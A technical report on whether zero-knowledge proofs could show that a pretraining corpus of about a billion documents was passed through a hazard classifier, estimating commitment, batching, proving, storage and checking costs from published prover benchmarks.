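# Proving that a hazard classifier was run on every document of a trillion-token corpus

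## What is to be proved, and over how much text

Pretraining is the first stage in making a large language model. The model learns to predict text from a corpus of hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before pretraining, some developers remove text about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from the corpus so that the model never learns what that text contains. They use a hazard classifier, a model (usually a small neural network) that scores each document for dangerous content, and drop the documents that score above a threshold.

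Outsiders have to take the developer's word that the classifier was run on every document. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that no technical means exists today of checking what a developer claims about a training run, including claims about data filters. An auditor with the corpus and the classifier could run the filter again, but developers have reasons not to share them. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by the research group EleutherAI, mentions competition and the risk of copyright suits over the training text. Sharing the classifier is also risky, since anyone with a copy can reword a dangerous document until it scores low.

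A zero-knowledge proof would get round the refusal. The developer would publish data that lets anyone verify that the filter gave the stated result, without disclosing the text or the classifier. Cryptographers can already make such proofs for single runs of a neural network. A filter is harder because it repeats the same modest computation for every document, perhaps a billion times, and proving every run may take an impractical amount of work. Nobody appears to have published a proof of this kind for a whole pretraining corpus.

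The task also doesn't fit neatly into one category of existing proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts these into proofs of inference (a fixed model gave this output on this input), proofs of training (each update step followed the declared procedure) and audit proofs (the training had some property, certified without covering all its arithmetic). Scoring one document is inference, but the auditor wants to know something about the whole corpus, which is closer to an audit.

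### How a hazard filter works

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a filter that Anthropic tested for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, given a written definition of harmful content. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of how much a classifier catches and how often it is right) of 0.96 on synthetic test documents. Because it was too expensive to run over the entire corpus, they fine-tuned a far smaller model, which scored 0.94, and used that to scan every document. Training on the filtered data lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Developers who filter with a small model to save money also reduce the size of each computation that a proof must cover.

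*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter in much more detail. The filter targets biology that could serve as groundwork for a weapon, and it has two stages. The first stage searches every document for 6,178 specialist terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly", which a language model extracted from papers that experts had marked as close to the target. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further review, and 91.58% of the pretraining documents pass in this way. In a test that included general web text, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target.

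The second stage can review the remainder. It is ModernBERT-Large, a compact network for classifying text, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It reads at most 8,192 tokens at once, so the researchers cut longer documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

For their two main filtered models, they filtered the pretraining text with only the keyword list, removing every document that contained two or more listed terms. They used the classifier for one of those models, and only on the annealing text, a smaller, higher-quality set that the model trains on last. For another model in the same release, they applied both the keyword list and the classifier to all the text, and this arrangement matters most here.

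The pipeline processed 550 billion tokens, about 500 billion for pretraining (409,935,485 documents) and 50 billion for annealing (89,061,637 documents). The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs and used less than 1% of the computing that training took. Going by the published percentages, the keyword list passes about 43 million of the 499 million documents to the classifier.

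A proof for this pipeline would have to cover two different computations. The neural network runs on those 43 million documents. For the other 456 million, the developer has to show that each contains fewer than two of 6,178 terms. Running that search takes very little computation, but a proof of it still has to account for the whole document, because no single passage can show that a term is absent. The keyword list therefore saves proving work only to the extent that a string search takes less work to prove than a neural network.

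Other filters have no low-compute first stage. Chen and colleagues scored the whole corpus with their small model. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a larger run with a different purpose, in which Essential AI used a model with half a billion parameters to label every document of a 24-trillion-token web corpus by topic, format and quality. Developers therefore already run one network over every document of a very large corpus, and a proof may have to cover all of that computation.

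### How many documents make a trillion tokens

A convenient rule of thumb is a thousand tokens per document, so a trillion-token corpus has about a billion documents. Published counts agree with this rule to within a factor of two. *DataComp-LM* (2024) gives the number of documents in DCLM-Baseline, a filtered English web corpus, and *Nemotron-CC* (2024) gives the number of tokens in it. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives both figures for FineWeb-2, a web corpus in more than a thousand languages. The last column is calculated by dividing one count by the other.

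| Text | Tokens | Documents | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text of O'Brien and colleagues | 500 billion | 410 million | 1,220 |
| Annealing text of O'Brien and colleagues | 50 billion | 89 million | 560 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 3 billion | 1,270 |
| FineWeb-2 | 3 trillion | 5 billion | 600 |

At these rates, a trillion tokens is between 0.8 and 1.8 billion documents. The annealing text averages fewer tokens per document because it includes 28.6 million instruction-following examples of about 300 tokens each. A corpus with many short documents needs more proofs for the same amount of text, though each proof covers less.

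A trillion tokens is no longer a large corpus. Dolma 3 Mix, the pretraining mix for the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025), has 5.9 trillion. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. FineWeb, an English web corpus, had 15 trillion when *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced it, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) now puts it above 18.5 trillion. A rule of thumb of a thousand tokens per document gives an estimate of roughly 6 billion documents for each of the first two corpora and 18 billion for FineWeb.

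The count also depends on when the developer filters. *Nemotron-CC* estimates that only 1.0 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens would survive a thorough removal of near-duplicates, so a developer who deduplicates first might have about a quarter as much to prove. A developer who filters straight after the crawl would have far more to prove, because DCLM-Pool, the unfiltered web text behind DCLM-Baseline, holds about 200 billion documents, or 67 for each one in the finished corpus.

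### Commitments and proofs

A proof involves a prover, here the developer, who makes it, and a verifier, who checks it and may be an auditor or any member of the public. The prover holds a witness, which is all the private values the statement depends on. For a filter, these are the text, the classifier's weights and every intermediate number the network computes to produce a score.

The developer must first use a commitment to fix which text and which classifier the proof covers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines a type of commitment suited to a long list of items. It is a short value that binds the prover to each item and its place in the list, and later lets the prover open one place without showing the others. It is usually built as a Merkle tree.

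With four documents, the developer first runs each through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same string. The developer then hashes the first two strings together, hashes the last two together, and hashes those two results to get the root of a hash tree, which it publishes. To prove later that document 3 was included, it shows the verifier that document, the hash of document 4, and the joint hash of documents 1 and 2. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the published one. The developer cannot feasibly substitute another text for document 3, and the other documents stay private. For a billion documents, the verifier needs only about 30 hashes along with the document, which take up less than a kilobyte at the common size of 32 bytes each.

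A commitment to web text also needs to mix in a secret random number. Without one, anyone could hash a public web page and look for the result among the hashes that an opening reveals. *ZKBoost* (2026), which deals with proofs of training for decision-tree models, writes the commitment to a message m as Com(m; r), where r is the random number.

A commitment of this sort to every document is a corpus commitment. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes the root of its dataset, hashed together with the training specification and the starting weights, before training begins, so it cannot later swap in a cleaner corpus for the audit. The root does not show whether the documents are hazardous. The proof has to show that, and it needs several properties to be useful.

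Completeness means that an honest developer can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a false statement almost never passes, and the small remaining chance is called the soundness error. Random checks keep this error small. Suppose a developer claims that two lists of a million numbers are identical, and the verifier wants to avoid comparing every entry. Each list defines a polynomial of degree below one million, and two different polynomials of that degree take the same value at fewer than a million points. The verifier picks a random point, working modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, and checks whether the two polynomials have the same value there. Lists that differ pass this check with a probability below one in two trillion. Many proofs about neural networks build on checks of this type. *ZKBoost* requires a stronger form of soundness, under which a prover whose proof passes must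 know a dataset and a model that fit the commitments.

Zero knowledge protects the developer because the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the witness. If a document scores 0.004 and the threshold is 0.0105, the value that O'Brien and colleagues settled on, the proof establishes that the score is under 0.0105 without revealing the score itself or any of the text or weights.

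*zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines a proof as succinct if its size and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation it covers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a combined proof about a training run would take up about 200 kilobytes, whereas FineWeb-2 takes up about 8 terabytes even when compressed. Succinctness reduces work only for the verifier. The prover has to carry out the original computation and then do much more work to make the proof. Prover overhead is the proving time divided by the time the same computation takes without a proof. With a billion documents, this ratio determines whether the approach is practical.

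### Three statements a developer could prove

"We filtered the corpus" can mean several things, and some take more work to prove than others. Let D be the raw corpus, the text before hazard filtering, and R the retained corpus, the text used for training. Let s(d) be the committed classifier's score for document d, and t the threshold.

- The *clean-corpus statement*: every retained document scores below the threshold. In symbols, s(d) < t for every d in R.
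- The *exact-filter statement*: the retained corpus is exactly the part of the raw corpus that scores below the threshold. In symbols, R = {d ∈ D : s(d) < t}.
- The *small-fraction statement*: at most a fraction f of the retained corpus scores at or above the threshold. In symbols, |{d ∈ R : s(d) ≥ t}| ≤ f · |R|.

Suppose a raw corpus has ten documents, one of them hazardous, and the developer removes that one along with two harmless ones. The clean-corpus statement is true of the seven that remain, but the exact-filter statement is false because the developer also removed two low-scoring documents.

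The clean-corpus statement takes less work to prove because it covers only R. The developer doesn't have to commit to the raw corpus or prove anything about the text it removed. For the exact-filter statement, the developer must prove the classifier's result for every document in D, and also prove that R contains every low-scoring document and nothing else. If the classifier removes 5% of the documents, this requires scoring only about one additional document for every nineteen retained.

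Putting a keyword list before the classifier considerably widens the gap between the numbers of classifier proofs the two statements need. In the annealing text of O'Brien and colleagues, the list escalated 9.36% of the documents to the classifier, which removed 4.96% of the total. The classifier therefore reviewed and kept about 4.4%, or 3.9 million documents. The clean-corpus statement needs classifier proofs only for these, while the exact-filter statement needs them for all 8.3 million escalated documents, more than twice as many. The developer could avoid some of the extra proving, since one high-scoring chunk is enough to show that a discarded document should have been removed.

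The extra money mostly pays for assurance about harmless text. The more expensive proof would show how much the filter removed and that the developer had not used it as cover for removing other material. But the developer chooses what to declare as D, and no proof about D can show that it was all the text the developer had. The clean-corpus statement is enough for an auditor concerned with hazardous knowledge, because such an auditor cares about the text the model trained on. That statement does not show that anyone ran the filter before training, since it would also be true of a corpus that never contained anything hazardous, but such a corpus would serve the auditor's purpose equally well.

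The small-fraction statement is the same as the clean-corpus statement when f is zero, and weaker for any larger f, because it allows some documents that the filter should have caught. If f is one in a million, a billion-document corpus may still contain a thousand of them. But the developer can support this statement without scoring every document. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a claim of this form, in which the fraction of the dataset that a public classifier flags must stay below a set limit. The developer opens sampled documents against the Merkle root, proves the classifier's result on each, and applies the Hoeffding bound, a standard limit on how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average.

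### Designs for the proof

The most direct design gives each retained document its own proof that it scores below the threshold. The developer could instead make one proof covering all billion classifier runs, with the work that depends only on the classifier shared across documents. Under sampling, the developer first publishes the corpus commitment, the verifier then picks documents at random, and the developer proves the scores of only those documents. This can support only the small-fraction statement. Sceptics doubt that any of this is practical yet, and for that reason *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* prefers to evaluate sampled records on machines cut off from any network, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative plan B "if and when they mature".

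## Which proving costs are paid once and which for every document

A batch proof covers several documents in a single run. The developer does the work that involves only the classifier's weights once per batch, but repeats the work that involves the text and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes from the text, for each document. Batching reduces the total work more when the shared work is large relative to the repeated work.

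### A matrix product over stacked documents

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of matrix products. Suppose two documents have one token each, and the network represents each token by two numbers. The developer stacks them as the rows of a matrix X, and the layer multiplies X by its weight matrix W to get Y:

- X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), one for each document.
- W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
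- Y = XW has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The sumcheck protocol spares the verifier from repeating this multiplication by replacing it with a check at a random point. To use it, the prover treats each matrix as a function that also has values away from its entries. With rows and columns numbered from 0, the function for Y is

Ỹ(r, c) = 19(1 − r)(1 − c) + 22(1 − r)c + 43r(1 − c) + 50rc.

Setting r and c to 0 or 1 gives back the four entries. X̃ and W̃ have the same form, and the rule for multiplying matrices holds for every r and c:

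Ỹ(r, c) = Σₖ X̃(r, k) · W̃(k, c), where k runs over 0 and 1.

The check then goes as follows, with small numbers in place of the very large ones that a real proof uses.

1. The verifier picks random values for r and c, say 2 and 3. The claimed Y gives Ỹ(2, 3) = 100.
2. The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = X̃(2, k) · W̃(k, 3), which here is (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
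4. Two claims remain, X̃(2, 4) = 9 and W̃(4, 3) = 16, and their product is indeed 144. The prover still has to show that each is true of the committed data.

If the developer had changed the 50 in Y to 51, step 1 would have given 106 and the true g would have failed step 3, so the developer would have had to send a false polynomial. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random k almost certainly exposes the false one. Larger matrices need more rounds of the same kind, one for each binary digit of k. In a full network, the verifier doesn't see Y either. The claim about Y comes from the check on the next layer, so the proof works backwards from the score to the text.

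If the developer adds two more documents, X gains two rows, but W stays the same and the check still ends with a single claim about W at a single point. To prove that claim, the prover opens the weight commitment, which means showing that the committed weights give the value 16 at that point. It does this once for the whole stack, however many documents are in it.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for large language models that runs on one GPU. If X has m rows, one for each token, and k columns, and W has k rows and n columns, computing the product XW takes mkn multiplications, and proving it takes on the order of mk + kn operations. The mk term grows with every token added to the batch. The kn term comes from the weights and stays fixed, so its share of the prover's work, n/(m + n), falls as the batch grows. If W has 1,000 columns, that share is half for a batch of one 1,000-token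 document and about 1% for a batch of a hundred such documents.

These savings depend on a protocol designed for matrix products. Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026) warn in *Jolt Atlas* that a general-purpose method handles the same product less efficiently. They cite an estimate that a general-purpose prover can be many times slower than the plain multiplication, while a specialized one can be slower by only a fraction of a percent.

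### Lookups, attention and activations

Between the matrix products, a network applies non-linear functions, which are awkward to express as sums and products. The prover instead uses a table of every valid input and output, and a lookup argument shows that each pair in the computation appears in the table. Sable uses a method named LogUp for this. Suppose the table contains the values 0 to 3 and the network used 2, 2 and 3. The prover commits to a tally of how often each entry occurs, and the verifier picks a random Z and checks that

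1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3).

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one for each table entry. If the network had used a 9, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 9), and no term on the right could match it. If the table holds input-output pairs, random coefficients first combine each pair into one number.

A batch can share the table, but each document adds its own terms on the left. There are many of these terms because Sable works in whole numbers and must also prove every rounding. A typical rounded value takes two lookups. Solberg counts 108 billion lookups for one 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32.5 billion parameters, and 431 billion for four sequences, about four times as many.

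Each tally has a fixed size, with one entry for each of the table's 67 million rows, but the number of tallies grows with the number of sequences. Sable does its arithmetic modulo a prime of about two billion, so that many copies of the same false value would add up to zero and escape the check. To prevent this, it splits the lookups into groups of at most about a billion, each with its own tally. One sequence requires 103 tallies and four require 416.

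Batching also doesn't reduce the work of proving attention, the step that compares each token with others in the same text. The number of comparisons grows with the square of a document's length, and documents in a batch aren't compared with one another, so proving a batch of separate documents takes less time than proving the same documents joined end to end. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove one sequence of 16,384 tokens.

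The prover has to commit to activations so that it cannot change them after seeing the verifier's random choices. In Sable, the prover commits to about 20 million numbers per token, for a model far larger than a typical hazard classifier.

### What the developer pays once

Committing to the model's weights is the clearest example of work done only once. Solberg quotes 986 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier prover, on a model with 13 billion parameters, and 2,324 seconds for Anthropic's FlashProve on one with 400 billion. Set-up can take longer than a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that DeepProve, a prover for small language models, took 295 to 460 seconds to set up and then 270 seconds to prove an input of 64 tokens. Spread over a billion documents, though, even FlashProve's 2,324 seconds comes to about two microseconds per document.

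Sable's set-up must be repeated for each model and batch shape, and every sequence in a batch must have the same length. Web documents vary in length, so a developer using this design would sort them into length groups, pad the shorter ones and repeat the set-up for each group. A few dozen repetitions would still be negligible for a large corpus, but the padding adds work to each document.

Every proof must also open the model's weights again. The best measurements of how long this takes come from proofs of fine-tuning, in which a small add-on to a fixed model is trained further. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports proof times for one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, at input lengths from 64 to 2,048 tokens. Opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length, varying by less than 1%, while the time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6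 seconds. Opening the weights therefore took about 30% of the 38-second proof for the shortest input and under 5% of the 253-second proof for the longest.

| Cost | How often it arises |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | Once per classifier (in Sable, once per batch shape) |
| Building the lookup tables | Once per classifier (in Sable, once per batch shape) |
| Opening the weights | Once per proof |
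| Checking the table's side of the lookups | Once per proof, plus a tally per billion lookups in Sable |
| Computing, committing to and opening activations | For every document, in proportion to its tokens |
| Lookups for rounding and non-linear functions | For every document, in proportion to its tokens |
| Attention | For every document, with the square of its length |

### How the costs grow with the number of documents

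The idea of exploiting regular structure in this way goes back to Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013). The paper builds on the GKR protocol, which proves a layered computation layer by layer with a chain of sumchecks. Earlier work had reduced the GKR prover's work to about S log S steps for a computation of S operations. According to Solberg, Thaler removed the log S factor for matrix products and for computations with a regular pattern, making the prover's work proportional to S.

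Running a classifier on many documents is what cryptographers call a data-parallel computation, because it consists of identical copies that never exchange data. If one run has S operations and the batch has B documents, each value's address consists of the document's number, which takes log₂ B binary digits, and the position within the run, which takes log₂ S.

- Prover time grows in proportion to B × S, because the prover must go through every value at least once.
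- The sumcheck part of the proof grows with log₂ B + log₂ S, because each digit of the address takes one round. Doubling the number of documents adds one round to a sumcheck, so going from one document to a billion adds about 30.
- The verifier's work on those rounds grows at the same rate. The verifier also needs a description of how the operations connect, but every copy has the same connections, so a description of one run is enough.

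Because of the commitments, though, proof size and checking time still grow with the number of documents. Sable stores committed values in columns of limited length and opens some entries of every column, so more documents mean more columns to open. Its proof grew from 134.8 MiB for one sequence to 239.0 MiB for four, and checking time on one processor core rose from 18.8 to 26.8 seconds. Checking time per sequence still fell from 18.8 to 6.7 seconds, a larger relative reduction than the prover's.

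Measurements on very small models show much the same growth. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, proved training steps for linear and logistic regression on credit card records, with at most 23 features and batches of up to 256 records. Proof size grew with the logarithm of the batch size, prover time grew in proportion to the size of the dataset, and verifier time depended only on the number of features. The largest steps took about 3 seconds to prove and 500 milliseconds to check. These models have so few weights that almost none of the proving work can be shared across records.

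Sharma's protocol also checks each record against a dataset that another party committed to beforehand, which adds 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds per record, regardless of the dataset's size. A filter proof must likewise tie every document to the corpus commitment. If it did so one document at a time, this would be another per-document overhead that batching would not remove.

### What batches have saved so far

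Solberg timed batches on three language models, using one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU and sequences of 4,096 tokens. The simplest model of the results is that proving k sequences takes T = a + bk seconds, where a is the time shared by the whole batch and b is the time each sequence adds. For Qwen2.5-32B, one sequence took 92.5 seconds (a + b) and four took 253.1 seconds (a + 4b), so a ≈ 39 and b ≈ 53.5. The last three columns of the table below come from this calculation. The largest possible saving is (a + b)/b, the factor by which an unlimited batch would reduce the time per sequence.

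| Model | One sequence | Four sequences | Shared part (a) | Each sequence (b) | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | 253.1 s | 39.0 s | 53.5 s | 1.7 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.7 s | 181.9 s | 52.3 s | 32.4 s | 2.6 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 121.8 s | 485.7 s | 0.5 s | 121.3 s | none |

Two points always fit a line, so these figures can't show whether the time grows linearly. Solberg couldn't get a third point at eight sequences because the proof ran out of GPU memory.

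Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only some of the weights, here 3.3 billion out of 30.5 billion. The proof has to account for all of them, which leaves more work to share between documents. The lack of any gain for Qwen3-32B is probably not a property of the model. Its batched run had to do without an optimisation that no longer fitted in memory, and Solberg couldn't explain part of the time it took.

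Only part of the shared 39 seconds is work on the weights. Solberg also attributes the gain to larger batches making better use of the GPU. In a profile of shorter, 8-layer proofs, the same two-point calculation suggests that the GPU was idle for about 40% of the shared part. Solberg's cost model, which counts operations and ignores delays, predicts 37.7 seconds for one sequence and 146.4 for four, which implies a shared part of only 1.5 seconds. The model considerably underestimates the real times, so this figure is weak evidence, but a better-engineered prover may well gain less from batching than Sable does.

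*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* provides a check using timings from a different system, zkLLM, although these come from lengthening one input instead of adding documents. For a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 33.6 seconds at 1,024 tokens and 47.8 seconds at 2,048. A straight line through these two times gives about 19 seconds that don't depend on length, plus 14 seconds for each 1,024 tokens. Going by the published breakdown, opening commitments took about 12 seconds at both lengths.

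The evidence is weak, with only one run at the shorter length and two at the longer. The refactored version of zkLLM used in that work also wrongly accepts a proof after someone alters the weights. Fixing this might require more computation on the weights, which would make the fixed part larger.

### Smaller classifiers and shorter documents

A hazard filter differs from these tests in two ways that affect the saving in opposite directions. One is that typical web documents have about a thousand tokens, compared with four thousand in the tests, so the shared work is a larger fraction of the time needed to prove each document alone. If the per-document time b shrinks in proportion to length, proving a 1,000-token document through Qwen2.5-32B would take about 39 + 13 = 52 seconds alone and 13 seconds in a very large batch, about a fourfold saving.

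But hazard classifiers are usually much smaller networks. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width (how many numbers represent each token), while the number of activations per token grows roughly with the width itself. In Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B, which has a width of 5,120, the weights require as many committed numbers as the activations for about 1,700 tokens. In a network a fifth as wide, they would require as many as the activations for about 340 tokens. By this count, proving 1,000-token documents in a large batch instead of one at a time would reduce the work per document by a factor of only about 1.3.

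Nobody appears to have published measurements of how proving time changes with batch size for a transformer classifier of this size. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports the closest measurements, for DeepProve on a 270-million-parameter version of the language model Gemma 3. Excluding the one-off set-up, a proof took 270 seconds for 64 tokens, 509 seconds for 256 and 1,278 seconds for 1,024. Each extra token added about 1.2 seconds between 64 and 256 tokens, and about 1.0 second between 256 and 1,024. Extending either trend back to zero tokens gives a fixed time of 190 to 250 seconds per proof.

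At 1,024 tokens, sharing all of that would reduce the proving work by a factor of about 1.2, close to the estimate from counting weights and activations. At 256 tokens the factor would be between 1.6 and 2, so sharing would help more in a corpus with many short documents. The longest input was run only once, and adding documents may not affect the work in the same way as adding tokens, but these results give no evidence that batching would reduce the proving work for a small classifier many times over at ordinary document lengths.

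The choice of prover matters far more. Sable took less than a tenth of DeepProve's time to prove four times as many tokens through a model about 120 times larger. The comparison is rough because the GPUs differ and Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge.

### The cost that remains for each document

Dividing T by the number of sequences gives b + a/k, and a/k soon becomes negligible as k grows. With the figures for Qwen2.5-32B, the time per sequence falls from 92.5 seconds alone to 63 in a batch of four, 57 in a batch of ten and 54 in a batch of a hundred. A batch of a thousand would save less than another half-second. A developer with a billion documents could therefore make ten million proofs of a hundred documents each with almost no more proving time than a single batch would take. Using fewer, larger batches would mainly help the verifier.

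Batching reduces prover overhead even less than it reduces proving time, because it also makes running the model without a proof more efficient. Solberg gives an overhead of 50 for one sequence and 45 for four. If we apply the two-point calculation to both the proofs and the plain runs, the limit is about 43. At least with this prover, total proving time in batches is still proportional to the corpus and dozens of times the time needed to run the classifier.

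To reduce that cost, a developer has to reduce the work for each token. One way is to avoid committing to values that the verifier can check indirectly. Benno and colleagues call these virtual polynomials, because the prover defines them from a smaller set of committed values. Sable similarly avoids committing to attention scores. Benno and colleagues also shrink their lookup tables while trying to preserve the model's accuracy. This reduces memory use, but a large batch already spreads the table's cost over many documents. The developer also still needs a lookup for every value the network uses.

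## A separate proof for each document

A developer who proves each document separately can't save time by sharing work between documents, but for a small classifier and documents of ordinary length, sharing would probably reduce proving time by a factor of only 1.2 or 1.3. Separate proofs split the job into a billion independent pieces, so any free GPU can take the next document without waiting for the others. The GPU doesn't need much memory. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) used only 2.4 GB of GPU memory to prove a 2,048-token run of OPT-350M, a language model close in size to ModernBERT-Large. Larger proofs need special designs to run in parallel. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) went from at most 174 tokens per minute to 1,855 by spreading the proving work over several machines, and *NANOZK* describes a prover that makes a separate proof for each layer of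 the model.

The developer can also start proving while the corpus is still growing. It needs each document's score immediately to decide whether to keep the document, but it can prove the score later. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) calls this "predict, then prove". If a machine crashes during a proof, the developer loses the work on only that document, which is less than two minutes of GPU time at the proving speed of Sun and colleagues' system.

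Separate proofs also make it easier to change the corpus. Suppose each proof refers to a commitment to its own document, and a publisher withdraws its articles. The developer removes those articles and their proofs, then rebuilds the hash tree, which takes very little computing. The other proofs remain valid, and the developer can reuse them for its next model if the classifier and threshold stay the same. A single proof about the old root would not apply to the new one.

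Finally, the developer can give the owner of a document, or an auditor, the proof for that document along with the hashes that link it to the corpus commitment. The recipient can check both without learning anything about the rest of the corpus.

### From test sets to corpora

South and colleagues designed their system for a developer who wants to prove a secret model's score on a public benchmark. Their software makes one proof for each test item, and each proof includes a hash of the model's weights so that the verifier can confirm that the same model produced every answer. The simplest way to publish the results is to zip all the proofs with the key needed to check them. They argue that these bundles stay small and quick to check even for large datasets, because nearly all the work is in making the proofs.

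This is reasonable for benchmarks. The paper's bundle for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, takes up less than 100 MB. The standard MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so each image needs less than 10 kB, and checking all the proofs at the measured 0.02 seconds each would take about three minutes. At the same rates, a billion documents would need up to 10 TB of storage and about 230 days of checking on one machine. These rates are for a tiny network with 3,600 parameters. For nanoGPT, a transformer with 250,000 parameters, each proof was 0.7 MB and took 2.69 seconds to check.

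A corpus also differs from a benchmark because its text is secret. South and colleagues point out that outsiders learn nothing from a result on a private dataset alone. They suggest publishing a hash of the dataset and proving facts about the data in separate proofs that refer to the same hash. A corpus commitment can serve as this hash. The developer would publish the billion document hashes, about 32 GB in total, and the verifier would recompute the root from them and confirm that every hash has a valid proof.

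Their plain bundle also reveals the model's output on every item, which someone could use to train a copy of the model. A filter proof can keep the scores private.

### Storage, checking and proving for a billion documents

Nobody appears to have measured separate proofs for a hazard classifier, so the totals here are extrapolated from results for other models. At 1,000 tokens per document and 4 bytes per token, a trillion-token corpus has a billion documents and about 4 TB of text. Sun and colleagues' proofs were all under 200 kB, so a billion of them would take up at most 200 TB, 50 times the size of the text. If each proof took half a second to check, checking them all would take about 16 years on one processor core.

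The table applies the same calculation to particular provers. The figures for GPT-2, a small language model, come from *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of its own prover and an older one, ZKML. The times assume that the verifier checks the proofs one at a time on the hardware used in each test.

| Prover | Model | Proof size | Time to check | Storage for a billion | Checking a billion |
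|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 101 kB | 0.35 s | 101 TB | 11 years |
| zkLLM | OPT-350M | 144 kB | 0.59 s | 144 TB | 19 years |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 188 kB | 3.95 s | 188 TB | 125 years |
| ZKML | GPT-2 | 7.8 kB | 12.1 s | 7.8 TB | 383 years |
| ezkl (South and colleagues) | nanoGPT | 0.7 MB | 2.69 s | 700 TB | 85 years |

A smaller classifier would reduce the storage only slightly. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the proof for a model with 13 billion parameters was only a third larger than the proof for one with 125 million. Their proofs are succinct, but each is still dozens of times the size of a typical web document.

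Other designs trade storage against time. A billion ZKML proofs would take up only about twice as much space as the text, but they are slow to check, and each took over an hour to make. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists a vendor's prover that is far faster, though the figures come from a blog post without peer review. Its proofs are 4.4 to 7.9 MiB each, so a billion would take up between 4.6 and 8.3 petabytes. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes proofs of constant size, made by having one proof verify others. The developer would still have to store a billion of these, unless it also merged the proofs of different documents.

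A well-funded auditor could handle these totals with some inconvenience. The auditor could store 200 TB on about ten large hard disks, and a thousand cores could do 16 years of checking in six days. The bundle is much less useful to members of the public, who would have to download 50 times as much data as the corpus contains and then rent data-centre computers to check it. If they relied on someone else's check instead, they would again be trusting an auditor.

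Proving is a much greater burden. Qu and colleagues' prover, zkGPT, took 21.8 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2 on a 16-core server, which comes to about 690 machine-years for a billion runs. That figure is probably far too low for documents of 1,000 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* infers from the size of the matrices that each run covered only about 32 tokens, and Qu and colleagues mention vectors of length 32 in their discussion of attention. If proving time grows in proportion to length, the total would be about 30 times higher, or more than 20,000 machine-years. Gailly and colleagues, who built a competing prover, describe zkGPT as a partial implementation that handles a single token of output. That limit matters less for a classifier than for a chatbot, because a classifier needs only one pass through the network for each input.

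### Checking a proof or running the classifier again

An auditor with access to the text and the classifier can run the classifier again instead of checking a proof. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) timed both options for a transformer with 32 million parameters in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*. They used the layer-by-layer GKR protocol on a network designed to consist mostly of sums and products, and left the remaining steps outside the proof. For one of the network's eight blocks and an input of eight tokens, reading and checking the proof took 0.207 seconds, while recomputing the block took 0.091 seconds. With all eight blocks spread over eight processor threads, checking was still 1.7 times slower than recomputing.

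The result doesn't carry over directly to a hazard classifier, because Liang and colleagues hadn't optimised their verifier and their network and input were very small. The time to recompute grows in proportion to the number of weights and tokens, while the time to check a proof generally grows more slowly, so checking compares better with recomputing for larger models and longer documents.

As a rough example, running OPT-350M on 2,048 tokens takes about 1.4 trillion operations, counting two per weight for each token. Qu and colleagues put the peak speed of their 16-core processor at 10.2 trillion operations per second, and that of an Nvidia A100 GPU at 312 trillion. At those speeds, one core would need at least 2.2 seconds, while the GPU could finish in about 5 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues took 0.59 seconds to check a proof of the same run. Checking the proof is therefore faster than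 rerunning the classifier on one core, but an auditor with a GPU could rerun it in less time.

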